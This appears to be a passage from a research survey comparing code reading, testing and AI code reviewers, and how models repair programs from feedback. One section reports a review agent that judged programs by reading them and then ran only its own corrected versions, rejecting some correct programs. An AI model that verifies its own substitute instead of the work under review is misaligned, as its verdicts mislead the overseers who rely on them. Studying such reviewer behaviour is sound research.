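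Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, participants worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they used the specification to choose inputs, without seeing the code. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement run at least once, and only afterwards compared the output with the specification.

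The professionals found an average of 5.1 faults per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 per hour compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. They had mostly used functional testing before and, contrary to these results, thought it was the most effective method. Among the students, reading did no better than functional testing.

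The methods also found different faults. The table gives the share of faults found in each class, averaged over all participants, with an example from the programs.

| Class of fault | Example | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (wrong assumptions about other parts of the program) | Ignores any input line that starts with "z" | 47% | 31% | 25% |
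| Control (the program takes the wrong path) | Prints a blank before the first word | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Computation (a wrong calculation) | Mislabels the axes of a graph | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Initialisation (a wrong starting value) | Allows 31 characters per line instead of 30 | 65% | 75% | 46% |

Reading was clearly better than both kinds of testing at finding interface faults, and functional testing was clearly better than the other methods at finding control faults. The examples suggest why. The program ignores lines that start with "z" because it uses that letter to mark an empty buffer. A reader can see this in the code, but a tester who can't see the code would find it only by happening to try a line that starts with "z". But the stray blank appears in almost every test run.

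The advantage of reading for interface faults may depend heavily on one program, which manages a list of up to five numbers and contains six of the 13 interface faults. Basili and Selby printed its source code, which shows that the six faults share a cause. One variable holds the number of elements in the list, but six routines are written as if it were one higher. For a list with one element, the program reports a length of zero, reports that the list is empty, returns zero instead of the first element and fails to delete that element. The other two routines let the list grow beyond five elements.

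This mistake is spread over many lines, the kind McAleese and colleagues left aside, but it is easy to put into words. A reviewer could write that six routines misread the variable, and a one-element list is enough to demonstrate the error in four of them. A reviewer who comments on each line separately would produce six reports and might never state the misunderstanding behind them. How easily a mistake can be described may therefore depend less on how spread out it is than on whether the scattered faults have a common cause.

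Readers in the experiment found about 56% of the faults where something was missing and 54% of those where something was wrong. They had the specification while they read, so they knew what the program was supposed to contain. Structural testers, who chose their inputs without the specification, found only 39% of the omissions. This supports the idea that omissions are hard to find mainly because a reviewer needs to know what should be there.

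Testers often overlooked faults that their tests had exposed. On average, the participants' tests made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but the participants reported only 70% of those, or just under half of all faults. Readers also judged their own performance more accurately. Among the professionals, readers' estimates of the share of faults they had found correlated strongly with the true share, at 0.79, while functional testers' estimates showed no correlation. An overseer may therefore not learn much by asking a tester whether the search was thorough.

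Later experiments favoured testing. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran a similar study eight times with students at four universities, using three C programs with seven faults each. Two testing methods, similar to those of Basili and Selby, revealed 79% and 78% of the faults, compared with 47% for reading in the six runs that included it. However, testers got credit for producing a test that would expose a fault, even if they didn't notice the wrong output. If these students missed wrong output as often as Basili and Selby's testers did, the 79% would fall to about 55%, and most of the gap would disappear.

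Juristo and colleagues also found that faults of the same class were easy to find in one program and hard to find in another. They concluded that the classes were too crude to predict which method would work. So the table above is more useful as evidence that reading and testing find different bugs than as a guide to which method to use for which bug.

### When AI reviewers can run code

A reviewer that can run programs may still mostly read them. Yang and colleagues compared AI review agents on public and private projects and found that the agents spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns.

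In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was meant to do, and the models assumed that it did this. A human reviewer might well make the same mistake. Running the condition on a suitable input would probably have exposed the fault, because a program's output doesn't depend on its comments.

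Even when an agent runs code, it may not run the program under review. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gave a coding agent 300 short Python programs, 157 of them with bugs, and allowed it to run code. The agent rejected all 157 faulty programs and 26 of the 143 correct ones. According to its logs, it ran commands for 171 programs. In 168 of those cases, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran the original program once.

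The agent accepted 117 programs without running any commands, and it rejected every program for which it ran one. It seems to have judged each program by reading it, then run code to check its own repair. Such a check can show that the repair works but not that the original was broken, which may be why running code didn't prevent false rejections. The agent's false rejection rate was 18%, higher than the 8.8% average of six reviewers but close to the 16.8% of a chat model without tools from the same company. The high rate may therefore come from the model rather than the tools.

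The benefit of execution also depends on what the reviewer learns from it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether weaker models can judge the work of stronger coding agents. When the reviewers received unchecked written evidence in a fixed structure, they caught more faulty changes but also rejected more correct ones, the same trade-off that McAleese and colleagues saw with longer critiques. When the reviewers then received results from each task's official tests, five of six improved on both measures on 122 new cases, and two judged every case correctly. A reviewer's size did not consistently predict how well it did.

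The official tests are close to an answer key, because the researchers also decided which changes were correct by running the code. Guo and colleagues therefore treat this result as an upper bound, and they see producing equally reliable checks without official tests as the main obstacle. A new feature often has no such tests yet. Someone has to work out what the program should do before they can write a test that catches a mistake, and a reviewer that misunderstands the feature can write a test that passes for the wrong reason.

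## AI review comments on real code changes

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turns comments that human reviewers wrote on pull requests into tests. Its dataset, c-CRAB, uses these tests to check whether an AI reviewer's comments on the same pull requests are enough to get the same problems fixed.

### Turning a comment into a test

One pull request in c-CRAB adds a check to python-telegram-bot, a library for building chat bots. The check should return False if a keyboard isn't a list of rows of buttons. The new code looks at `keyboard[0][0]`, the first button in the first row. A human reviewer pointed out that it does this before checking that the rows are lists, so the input `[1]` would raise an exception. With that input, `keyboard[0]` is the number 1, and Python can't take the first element of a number.

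GPT-5.2 turned this comment into a short test that calls the check with `[1]` and passes only if the result is False. Zhang and colleagues accepted a test only if it failed on the code under review and passed on the later version, in which the author had addressed the comment. When a test didn't meet that condition, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to three attempts in all.

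AI reviewers then commented on the original pull request. One of them, Codex, wrote that `[]`, `[[]]` and `[1]` could all raise errors instead of returning False. The coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, revised the code using Codex's comments, and the revised code passed the test.

The two comments share so little wording that a standard measure of overlapping phrases gives them a score of 0 out of 100. Benchmarks that compare wording would have missed this match, but any Python programmer can see it because both comments contain the same witness.

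### The right problem and the wrong fix

In a pull request to PostHog, an analytics tool, the author added a field for a list of column names and limited each name to 200 characters. A human reviewer asked for a `TextField` instead, a type meant for text of any length. Claude Code also objected to the limit and warned that longer names might fail to save, but it suggested either documenting the limit or raising it to 400 characters to match a similar field elsewhere in the project. The coding agent raised the limit, and the revised code failed the test, which checks for `TextField` in the source code.

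Zhang and colleagues reasonably count this against the AI comment, because a limit of 400 still breaks on a name of 401 characters. When they used a model to compare the two comments, its output correctly stated that both raised the same concern but left out the difference in the fix.

The human reviewer's explanation is the weaker of the two. The reviewer worried that three names of 60 characters would use up the space, but the limit applies to each name separately, and even joined they come to only 180 characters. The human comment therefore led to a good edit for a mistaken reason, and c-CRAB gives it full marks because the test checks only the edit. A pass shows that a comment led to the desired change, which is the last of the five steps, but doesn't show whether the overseer could have confirmed what the comment said.

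Like this one, 192 of the 234 tests are structural, meaning that they inspect the source code, for example by searching for a word or pattern. The other 42 are behavioural, meaning that they run the code and check what it does. Two of the researchers compared 50 tests with the comments behind them and report 84% agreement. The problem cases included tests that covered only part of a comment and tests tied too closely to one particular fix.

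Some mistakes can't be caught by running the code, and structural tests are a crude way to find them. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to extend an addition function to more types of number. Of 23 model set-ups, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. Every copy adds correctly, so the code passed all the functional tests, but each further type will need another copy. Across all the tasks, 13.3% of attempts passed every functional test but failed a structural one. No input exposes such a fault, so a critic has to argue that the code will be harder to change later. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what counts as good structure, and many programmers would accept four copies of a one-line function.

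### How the AI reviewers scored

Zhang and colleagues ran four AI reviewers on 184 pull requests, which changed 418 lines on average. The table shows the share of tests the revised code passed.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests (42) | Structural tests (192) | All tests (234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
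| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

At least one of the four tools led to a pass on 97 tests, or 41.5%. Codex matched Claude Code on behavioural tests with a quarter as many comments, which fits OpenAI's stated policy of having its reviewer report only its most valuable findings. With 42 behavioural tests, though, a tie between three tools could be chance. On structural tests, Claude Code did almost twice as well as Codex. A long list of suggestions may be more likely to include the specific edit a structural test checks for, but Devin Review wrote just as many comments and did worse, so the number of comments can't be the whole explanation.

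A developer would have had to read about 18 of Claude Code's comments for each test passed, or about seven of Codex's. But two annotators examined 92 AI comments on six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful. The AI reviewers seem to have raised mostly valid points that differed from the ones people had raised.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between making useful comments and finding the important problem. It tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each known to have introduced a bug. Model judges rated 78.0% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it identified only 8.1% of the known bugs. An overseer who found most of its comments sensible could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches. What counts as useful is also partly subjective. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments by another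 reviewer in the study, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

### Why the human reviewers scored 100%

c-CRAB gives human reviewers a score of 100%, but this says nothing about how good they are. The researchers had 481 human comments with a working test. They gave each comment to the coding agent and kept only those from which the agent produced code that passed, within a fixed number of attempts. That left 234 comments. Every human comment in the final set is therefore one that this same agent had already turned into a passing fix.

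This selection is sensible because if the agent can fix a problem with the human comment but not with an AI comment, the AI comment is probably at fault, not the agent's coding. It makes the comparison among the four AI reviewers fair, but the comparison with people much less informative. People would have scored about 49% on all 481 comments. The AI reviewers' scores on that larger set are unknown. But even if none of Claude Code's comments had led to a fix for the 247 discarded problems, it would have scored 16%, and its gap with people would be 33 points instead of 68.

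The 247 discarded comments are more useful for studying what words can convey. In each case, the pull request's author had made a change that passed the test, usually after reading the comment, but the agent failed when given the same comment and the code. The comment may have been too terse for a reader who hadn't worked on the project, or the agent may have understood it but lacked the skill to carry it out. The test may also have required a particular implementation that the comment never mentioned, which the researchers know happened in some of the tests they kept. Nobody has reported how many of the 247 failures had each cause, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of human review comments are unclear. It would also be wrong to treat the remaining 234 comments as typical.

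An earlier filter had an even larger effect, removing 718 of the original 1,313 comments because they asked questions, gave praise or raised concerns that no test could settle. In the end, 18% of the 1,313 remained. Mistakes that a reviewer could describe only vaguely, or that were matters of taste, had little chance of getting into c-CRAB.

### Which kinds of problem the AI reviewers raised

Two of the researchers sorted the comments into ten categories. Robustness covers edge cases such as the malformed keyboard, functional correctness covers wrong behaviour, and design covers how a change fits with other parts of the software. Maintainability covers readability, organisation and consistency with the project's habits. The other six are testing, compatibility, documentation, error handling, efficiency and security.

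AI comments led to fixes most often for robustness and functional correctness and least often for documentation and design. The four tools' pass rates for maintainability ranged from 7.9% to 27.0%. The AI reviewers wrote about robustness and testing more often than people did, and about design, documentation and maintainability much less often.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that robustness and correctness problems are easier because they tend to be visible in the changed lines, while the others depend on the wider project. That seems plausible, but the low maintainability scores could also partly reflect the tests. Robustness problems are the most likely to have a failing input, while maintainability problems are the most likely to have a structural test that rejects a reasonable alternative.

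Developers may also have instructed the AI reviewers to avoid such comments. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reprints the instructions for an AI reviewer, which rule out comments on style preferences that the project hasn't written down and on "anything requiring interpretation or judgment calls". If the tools in c-CRAB had similar instructions, they left out design comments partly because their developers chose to exclude them.

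### How developers answered CodeRabbit

c-CRAB takes a human comment as its standard. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, looked instead at what developers said when an AI reviewer commented on their own work. The reviewer was CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial tool that draws on the project's files, its open issues and automatic code checkers. The study covers 31,073 comments in 239 public projects, from September 2023 to September 2025.

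Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, by changing the code or promising to, and rejected 56.3%. The remaining 7.3% started a discussion among the developers. The researchers read 297 of the exchanges and had GPT-5.1 label the rest, after checking that it mostly agreed with them.

Lin and colleagues divided the comments into functional ones, about faults that could make the program fail, and ones about how easy the code will be to understand and change (labeled "maintainability" in the table).

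| Type of comment | Number | Accepted | Rejected as invalid | Rejected as at odds with the developers' practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, all | 23,581 | 36.5% | 35.1% | 21.1% |
| Functional defects only | 13,457 | 36.2% | 35.8% | 20.7% |
| Maintainability, all | 7,492 | 35.8% | 25.1% | 31.6% |

Developers accepted functional and maintainability comments at nearly the same rate, which is surprising given the c-CRAB results. When they rejected a comment, they were more likely to call it wrong if it was about functionality and unwanted if it was about maintainability.

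In one exchange, CodeRabbit warned that a web page would keep loading more results forever. The developer replied that the server reports whether there is another page, so the loading stops. Someone who sees only the changed lines can't refute the warning. In another exchange, CodeRabbit advised adding error handling to a function that fetches data. The developer answered, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." CodeRabbit's comment was correct and easy to understand, and explaining it further would not have changed the developer's decision.

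"Invalid" is a broader label than "false" because it also covers comments outside the purpose of the pull request and comments that repeat something already dealt with. Comments that developers rejected as false alarms make up 43.3% of all rejections and 24% of the comments studied. Lin and colleagues traced 43.4% of these false alarms to a misreading of the code under review. In one case, CodeRabbit commented that a function used names the file didn't import, and the developer replied that the function no longer existed. Another 43.0% came from misunderstanding how the system as a whole was designed to work, and 10.3% from not seeing code in other files. So a reader could expose a large minority of the false alarms just by rereading the changed lines, but would need knowledge of the project to refute most of the others.

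A developer's verdict isn't proof either. Trębacz sometimes needed an hour to discover that a Codex comment was right, and few people spend that long before replying. The claim about the web page, for instance, depends on the developer being right that the server always reports correctly.

A more serious limit is that the study includes only comments that received a reply. CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments on code in these projects, and developers answered 9.3% of them. They openly accepted 3.4% of all comments and openly rejected 5.3%, and what they thought of the rest is unknown. Developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have a reason to explain why, which would make the measured rejection rate too high. But developers who find the tool useless may ignore it, which would make the rate too low. The comparison between types of comment is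 probably more reliable than the overall rates, unless developers are more likely to argue about maintainability than about bugs.

The labelling also leaned towards rejection. GPT-5.1 had to label a reply as a rejection unless it signalled agreement or action, or brought in another developer by name. A reply that only asked CodeRabbit a question would presumably count as a rejection.

CodeRabbit improved over the two years: the share of its comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month. Among the rejected comments, the share that were invalid fell, and the share that conflicted with developers' practice grew correspondingly. As a reviewer makes fewer factual mistakes, disagreements about what developers want for the project make up a larger share of the rejections.

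Lin and colleagues also tried to predict rejections from the comment and the changed code alone, which is roughly what a hurried overseer sees. Their best small model, trained on earlier replies, reached an F1 score of 76%. If 56% of the test comments were rejected, as in the full set, always predicting rejection would score 72%. The text of a comment is apparently a weak predictor of how its recipient will judge it.

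### Whether the pattern holds in later benchmarks

Later in 2026, a separate team, Yang and colleagues, tested newer models and got results that support some of the pattern in c-CRAB. They collected bugs that people caught before a change was merged and bugs that people discovered only afterwards. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second in its top five comments. c-CRAB could not have measured the second figure, because its tests all come from problems that a human reviewer noticed.

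People were better than the AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems and worse at catching severe bugs and threats to reliability. This agrees with c-CRAB, even though Yang and colleagues excluded comments about style, naming and reorganising code, which left the more bug-like maintainability problems in their data. AI reviewers did much better on bugs visible in the changed lines than on other bugs. Such bugs made up 46.1% of the tasks from public projects and 22.8% of those from one company's private code, but that difference accounts for only about a fifth of the drop in performance on private code.

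In *CR-Bench-v2*, the two best reviewers that Pereira and colleagues tested also found a larger share of the high-severity bugs (46% and 49%) than of the medium-severity ones (27% and 26%).

The difference between functional and maintainability problems is much less clear in *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Zheng and colleagues tested seven models on 2,269 reviews that went through several rounds of comments and revisions. On average, the models identified 56% of missing checks, the category closest to the keyboard example, and 50% of logic errors, compared with 39% of problems with code organisation and 41% of problems with layout and style. For these categories, the ranking is the same as in c-CRAB, with smaller gaps. But the models also identified 51% of problems with type annotations and docstrings (descriptions written in a fixed place in the code), and only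 40% of performance problems, which are functional.

The docstrings suggest that a reviewer may do better when it can point to a rule, whichever category the problem belongs to. Many languages and projects have explicit rules for annotations and docstrings, while choosing a good variable name or a sensible way to split up a file takes judgement. The models averaged 43% on names, comments and other wording. Having a rule to point to may also have helped the Lojban expert in *FindTheFlaws*.

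The gaps may also be smaller because the models in this test could read the earlier review discussion, and some of the problems were still open from previous rounds. A model could therefore get credit for repeating a human reviewer's point about code organisation that it would not have raised by itself.

### Mistakes that depend on a project's conventions

In one c-CRAB pull request, to the machine-learning library PyTorch Lightning, a human reviewer asked the author to use `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` instead of `IS_COLAB` for consistency with the existing code. The changed lines don't show that one form is preferred, and a test of the program's behaviour probably wouldn't either.

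A break with a project's conventions can be easy to explain even when the convention is hard for an outsider to discover. A critic can write that the rest of the project uses a different form and quote two places where it does, which the code's author can confirm with a quick search. The low scores of AI reviewers on maintainability are therefore mainly evidence about the first of the five steps, finding the mistake, and don't show that such mistakes are hard to explain.

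An AI reviewer can apply a project's conventions only if there is some evidence of them to learn from. Otherwise it misses real violations and reports false ones. Of the developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 32% said that at least half the time AI review gave incorrect feedback because it lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. Zheng and colleagues attributed 22.4% of their models' false alarms to ignorance of a project's or field's conventions. In these cases, the models reported sound code as faulty because it departed from general advice.

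*Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports on 156 findings that human reviewers made and a set of AI reviewers missed. Of these, 34% involved conventions of the project's framework and 18% involved knowledge of the subject area. However, the AI reviewers were not meant to look for conventions, so the 34% reflects their assignment as much as any inability.

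As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues recommend writing the conventions down. Many projects now have files such as `AGENTS.md` that tell coding agents which commands to run and which practices to follow. Under instructions like those in *AACR-Bench*, a written rule also allows an AI reviewer to report what would otherwise be a matter of taste.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such instruction files and found that about 72% received no substantive review of those changes. It also tested whether three AI reviewers with access to the whole project would raise the same concerns as people. Of 1,912 human concerns, each AI reviewer raised between 1.3% and 3.9%, and the three together raised 6.9%.

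These rates are far below the 20% to 32% in c-CRAB, but the two aren't directly comparable because c-CRAB dropped four-fifths of the human comments, including all those a test couldn't check, while Yang, He and Zhou kept every concern that held up when they checked it. Codex's 1.3% is also partly due to brief dismissals, which made up about a third of its reviews and never engaged with the instructions. OpenCode and Claude Code wrote substantive reviews of the instructions and still raised only 3.9% and 3.2% of the human concerns.

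Yang, He and Zhou argue that AI reviewers can check facts but cannot tell whether a rule is worth having. Their figures support this only in part. The three reviewers together objected that an instruction was trivial in only one of 146 cases. But the best of them caught 5% of the rules that people considered unwarranted and 5% of the factual errors. None noticed any of the 38 references to files or practices that had never existed, although a search of the project should expose many of these. The reviewers caught so few problems in any category that the ranking of categories could easily change with another sample.

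Whether a rule is correct can depend on the date. In one example, an instruction file named Java 21 as the current long-term-support version, and a human reviewer had confirmed this. Codex and Claude Code both objected that the latest was Java 25. Yang, He and Zhou describe this as something both model families made up. But Java 25 did become a long-term-support version in September 2025, so the AI reviewers may have judged an older file by newer facts. A developer who looked up the objection today would find it true, and would need to know when the file was written to see why the human reviewer had disagreed.

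## Repairing programs from explanations and from test results

Once an overseer accepts that a program is wrong, a person or, increasingly, a model has to repair it. The model can work from an explanation of the bug, the result of running the program, or both. Comparing the repairs should show which bugs a model can fix from an explanation alone. This comparison is hard because a model often gets a program right on its second attempt without any feedback.

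### Self-debugging and self-repair

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had models explain their own code in plain language and then correct it. On database queries, where the models had no tests to run, this raised accuracy by two to three percentage points. On other tasks, where they also had test results, the gain was as high as 12 points. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, found that self-repair often gave little or no gain over using the same computation to write new programs. The models' explanations seemed to be the weak point. When human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the bugs, the share of GPT-4's repairs that worked rose from 33% to 53%. GPT-4 made the repairs in both cases, so this is good evidence that a better explanation leads to more fixes.

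Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, gave models a list of bug types and the error messages from their failed programs, and had them write a critique before correcting the code. The pass rate rose by 29.2% after two rounds. We can't tell from that figure alone how much the critique contributed, since the models also had the error messages and two more attempts.

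### Comparing feedback with another attempt

Suppose a model has failed 100 programming tasks, and each new attempt at any of them has a 10% chance of success. (These numbers are invented.) With four new attempts per task and no feedback, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the model solves about 34 tasks. Now suppose the model instead sees its failed program and the test results before each of the four attempts, and solves 30 tasks. A researcher who compares this with the original failures will report that feedback repaired 30 programs, even though the model would have solved about four more by trying again without feedback.

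A second control can show where the loss comes from. Suppose the model sees its failed program and a notice that it is wrong, but no test results, and solves 22 tasks. Then seeing the failed program reduced the number of tasks solved by 12 (34 − 22), and adding the test results raised it by eight (30 − 22). The test results contain useful information, but the model would have done better seeing neither them nor the failed program.

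The same problem arises when researchers judge a critique by whether a working fix follows, as c-CRAB does with review comments. A coding agent might repair some of the code after learning only that something is wrong with it, so a successful repair gives an overseer weak evidence that the explanation was correct.

### Two experiments with small models

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) used both kinds of control. It tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) on two collections of short Python exercises. İşcan used 290 cases in which a model had failed an exercise eight times. The model then had four more attempts under each condition. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the exercise's basic tests and a further set that the model never saw.

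| What the model saw besides the exercise | Cases solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (trying again) | 26 |
| An instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 23 |
| Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| Its failed program and the instruction | 8 |
| Its failed program, the instruction and general advice | 11 |
| Its failed program, the instruction and up to six failed tests | 26 |

The models solved fewer cases when they saw the failed program, but adding the failed tests reversed that loss. The content of the tests seems to matter, because general advice in the same layout helped much less. The models solved 22 cases only with the real test results and seven only with the general advice. However, feedback never did better overall than trying again. The best feedback condition and trying again each solved 20 cases that the other did not. Feedback might suit some bugs better, but two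 rounds of trying again would also solve somewhat different cases.

İşcan concludes that a counterexample from running the program helps, and that verbal self-critique or another look at the failed code does not. The experiment supports the claim about counterexamples, though in a small extra sample of 60 cases the real test results did slightly worse than the general advice. It doesn't test the claim about verbal self-critique, since no condition asked a model to criticise its program in words. For that claim, İşcan relies on earlier work in the same project, including a test in which a small model used a written rubric to choose among its own programs and did no better than chance.

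İşcan found a hint, after the fact, that test results help most when a program is nearly right. In the 109 cases where the model's best earlier program had passed at least a third of the basic tests, the model solved ten more cases when given the failed program and tests together than when it tried again without them. In the 159 cases where that program had passed none, it solved eight fewer. But in follow-up experiments on the nearly right programs, neither the model's own code nor a record of what happened when the code ran helped more than filler text in the same layout.

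Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar experiment with three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on 378 short Python exercises. Whenever the first attempt failed, the model had up to eight more. In the first condition, it saw only its failed program and a notice that the program had failed. In the second, it also saw a failing input, the expected output and the actual output. In the third, it saw the same information as in the second, but had to write a diagnosis of the failure before rewriting the program. The table gives the share of all exercises solved by the end.

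| Parameters | First attempt only | Trying again | Program and notice | Program and test result | Program, test result and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, showing it the test results appears to add 12.2 points to the first attempt, but trying again from scratch adds 18.3. Verma's explanation is that models tend to copy a failed program when they can see it. When the model could see its failed program, 33% to 68% of new attempts were almost identical to the previous one, compared with 2% to 14% when it started from scratch.

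The written diagnosis is the only condition in either experiment that tests a model's own words. It reduced the copying somewhat, but it improved on test results alone by at most 1.8 points and used two to three times as much text. Because the model wrote the diagnosis itself, this is weak evidence of how it would respond to a good explanation from someone else.

### Why the two results differ

İşcan found that test results help a model that can see its failed program, while Verma found no detectable benefit beyond a notice of failure. The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, because both researchers tested the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model. The choice of control doesn't explain it either, because both experiments showed the model its failed program and compared test results with a bare notice of failure. Test results raised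 the number of solved cases from 8 to 26 in İşcan's experiment but didn't change the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score in Verma's.

The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. The experiments share one collection of exercises, but Verma had the models retry everything they had failed once, while İşcan used only cases with eight failures. Information helps a model less if it would soon succeed by luck. İşcan's models also saw up to six failed tests and the best program so far rather than the latest one. Any of these differences could matter, and neither experiment separates their effects.

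The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Verma repeated the main comparison with a more precise version of the smallest model and with two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, for six set-ups in all. Adding test results to the failed program never lowered the score, and it raised the score by 0.8 to 2.6 points in five of the six. Verma could not distinguish any of these gains from chance. But the largest gain, 2.6 points, is about ten of the roughly 150 exercises that the 3-billion-parameter model had failed at first, a proportion close to İşcan's net gain of 18 cases in 290. Test results may well have a modest benefit that Verma's experiment was too small to confirm.

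Neither experiment found a kind of feedback that clearly beat trying again. This finding applies only to small models and short exercises. Verma found that seeing the failed program did less harm to models with better first attempts. The harm was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the exercises at first and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. This harm could easily disappear in the much larger models behind commercial coding tools.

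### Compiler errors and logical errors

Some bugs prevent a compiler from translating a program into a form the computer can run, and its error message usually gives the line number. Other bugs, called logical errors, let the program run but make it do the wrong thing. We might expect a model to fix compiler errors from the compiler's message but to need test results to fix logical errors.

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, tested this in Java, building on an earlier Python benchmark called FeedbackEval. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, make two faulty versions of each of 50 correct programs, one with a compiler error and one with a logical error. The same model then had one attempt to repair each faulty version.

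| Feedback | Compiler errors repaired | Logical errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 46 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Compiler message | 47 of 50 | not tested |
| Test result | not tested | 41 of 50 |
| Written explanation | 39 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

The model hardly needed the compiler message, because 92% of the compiler errors were syntax errors, which a model that knows Java can usually spot by reading the code. Syntax errors also matter less in practice than functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing. When Dou and colleagues sorted the bugs in model-written Python into three main types, functional bugs were the most common and syntax errors were the rarest.

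More surprisingly, the test results didn't help with logical errors. One reason may be that they showed little more than that the code was wrong. The tests checked whether a condition was true, and a failure typically came without a custom message about what the program should have returned. The bugs may also have been unusually easy for GPT-4o-mini, which had introduced them itself. It repaired 86% of the programs when told only that the code was wrong, so better feedback couldn't have improved the score much.

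Lalonde and colleagues also repeated part of the original Python benchmark with two larger models, and test results did help these models. GPT-4o repaired 60.4% of programs with test results and 57.5% with a bare request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 66.6% with test results and 62.5% with a bare request. GPT-4o's improvement came entirely from tasks based on real projects, where test results raised its success rate from 35.7% to 42.1%. They made almost no difference on short exercises. This fits the idea that running a program helps when the code and its description don't contain enough information to show what is wrong.

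The written explanations did worst in Java, although the difference was statistically clear only for compiler errors. In Python, GPT-4o repaired only 50.2% of programs with an explanation, seven percentage points lower than without one. FeedbackEval calls these explanations "human feedback", but GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and the larger models may have followed bad advice from a weaker one. GPT-4 repaired many more programs in the experiment by Olausson and colleagues, where human programmers wrote the explanations. So the low scores are better evidence against explanations from a weak model than against explanations in general.

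### Security flaws with a bare warning or an explanation

Ordinary tests often miss security flaws, because the program works correctly for anyone who isn't attacking it. Suppose a function unpacks archives into the directory `/tmp/`. It handles normal archives correctly, but if an archive contains a file named `../x`, where the two dots mean "go up one directory", the function will write that file outside `/tmp/`. As with the `/safedir` bug that CriticGPT found, one file name is enough to demonstrate the flaw.

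*Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses this function to compare two kinds of feedback. One is a bare warning from CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses without running it. The warning gives the line and a sentence about users being able to influence file paths. Given only this warning, a model tidied up each file name and removed leading slashes, which leaves `../x` unchanged. When the model instead received GPT-4o's explanation of how the attack works and what to check, it added a test that every file would end up inside `/tmp/`, which fixes the flaw.

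The difference was much smaller across three benchmarks and eight models. The table shows the average share of programs that contained the flaw each task was designed to provoke.

| Benchmark | Before repair | After a bare warning | After GPT-4o's explanation | After the model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT | 8.5% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| SecurityEval | 20.7% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 18.7% |
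| CyberSecEval | 17.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 12.7% |

GPT-4o's explanation helped about one percentage point more than the warning on the first two benchmarks, but less than the warning on the third, CyberSecEval. Yan and colleagues suspect that because programs in CyberSecEval tend to have several flaws each, the explanations are longer and ask for several changes at once. Weaker models may carry out only some of them. But the researchers checked the quality of GPT-4o's explanations only on the other two benchmarks, so the explanations may simply have been worse on CyberSecEval.

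The models' own explanations helped mainly when the model was strong. On SecurityEval, GPT-4o reduced its rate of flawed programs from 25.6% to 9.9% by using its own explanations to repair them, while the rate for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 24.0% to 27.1%. When Llama 3.1 used GPT-4o's explanations instead, its rate fell to 15.7%.

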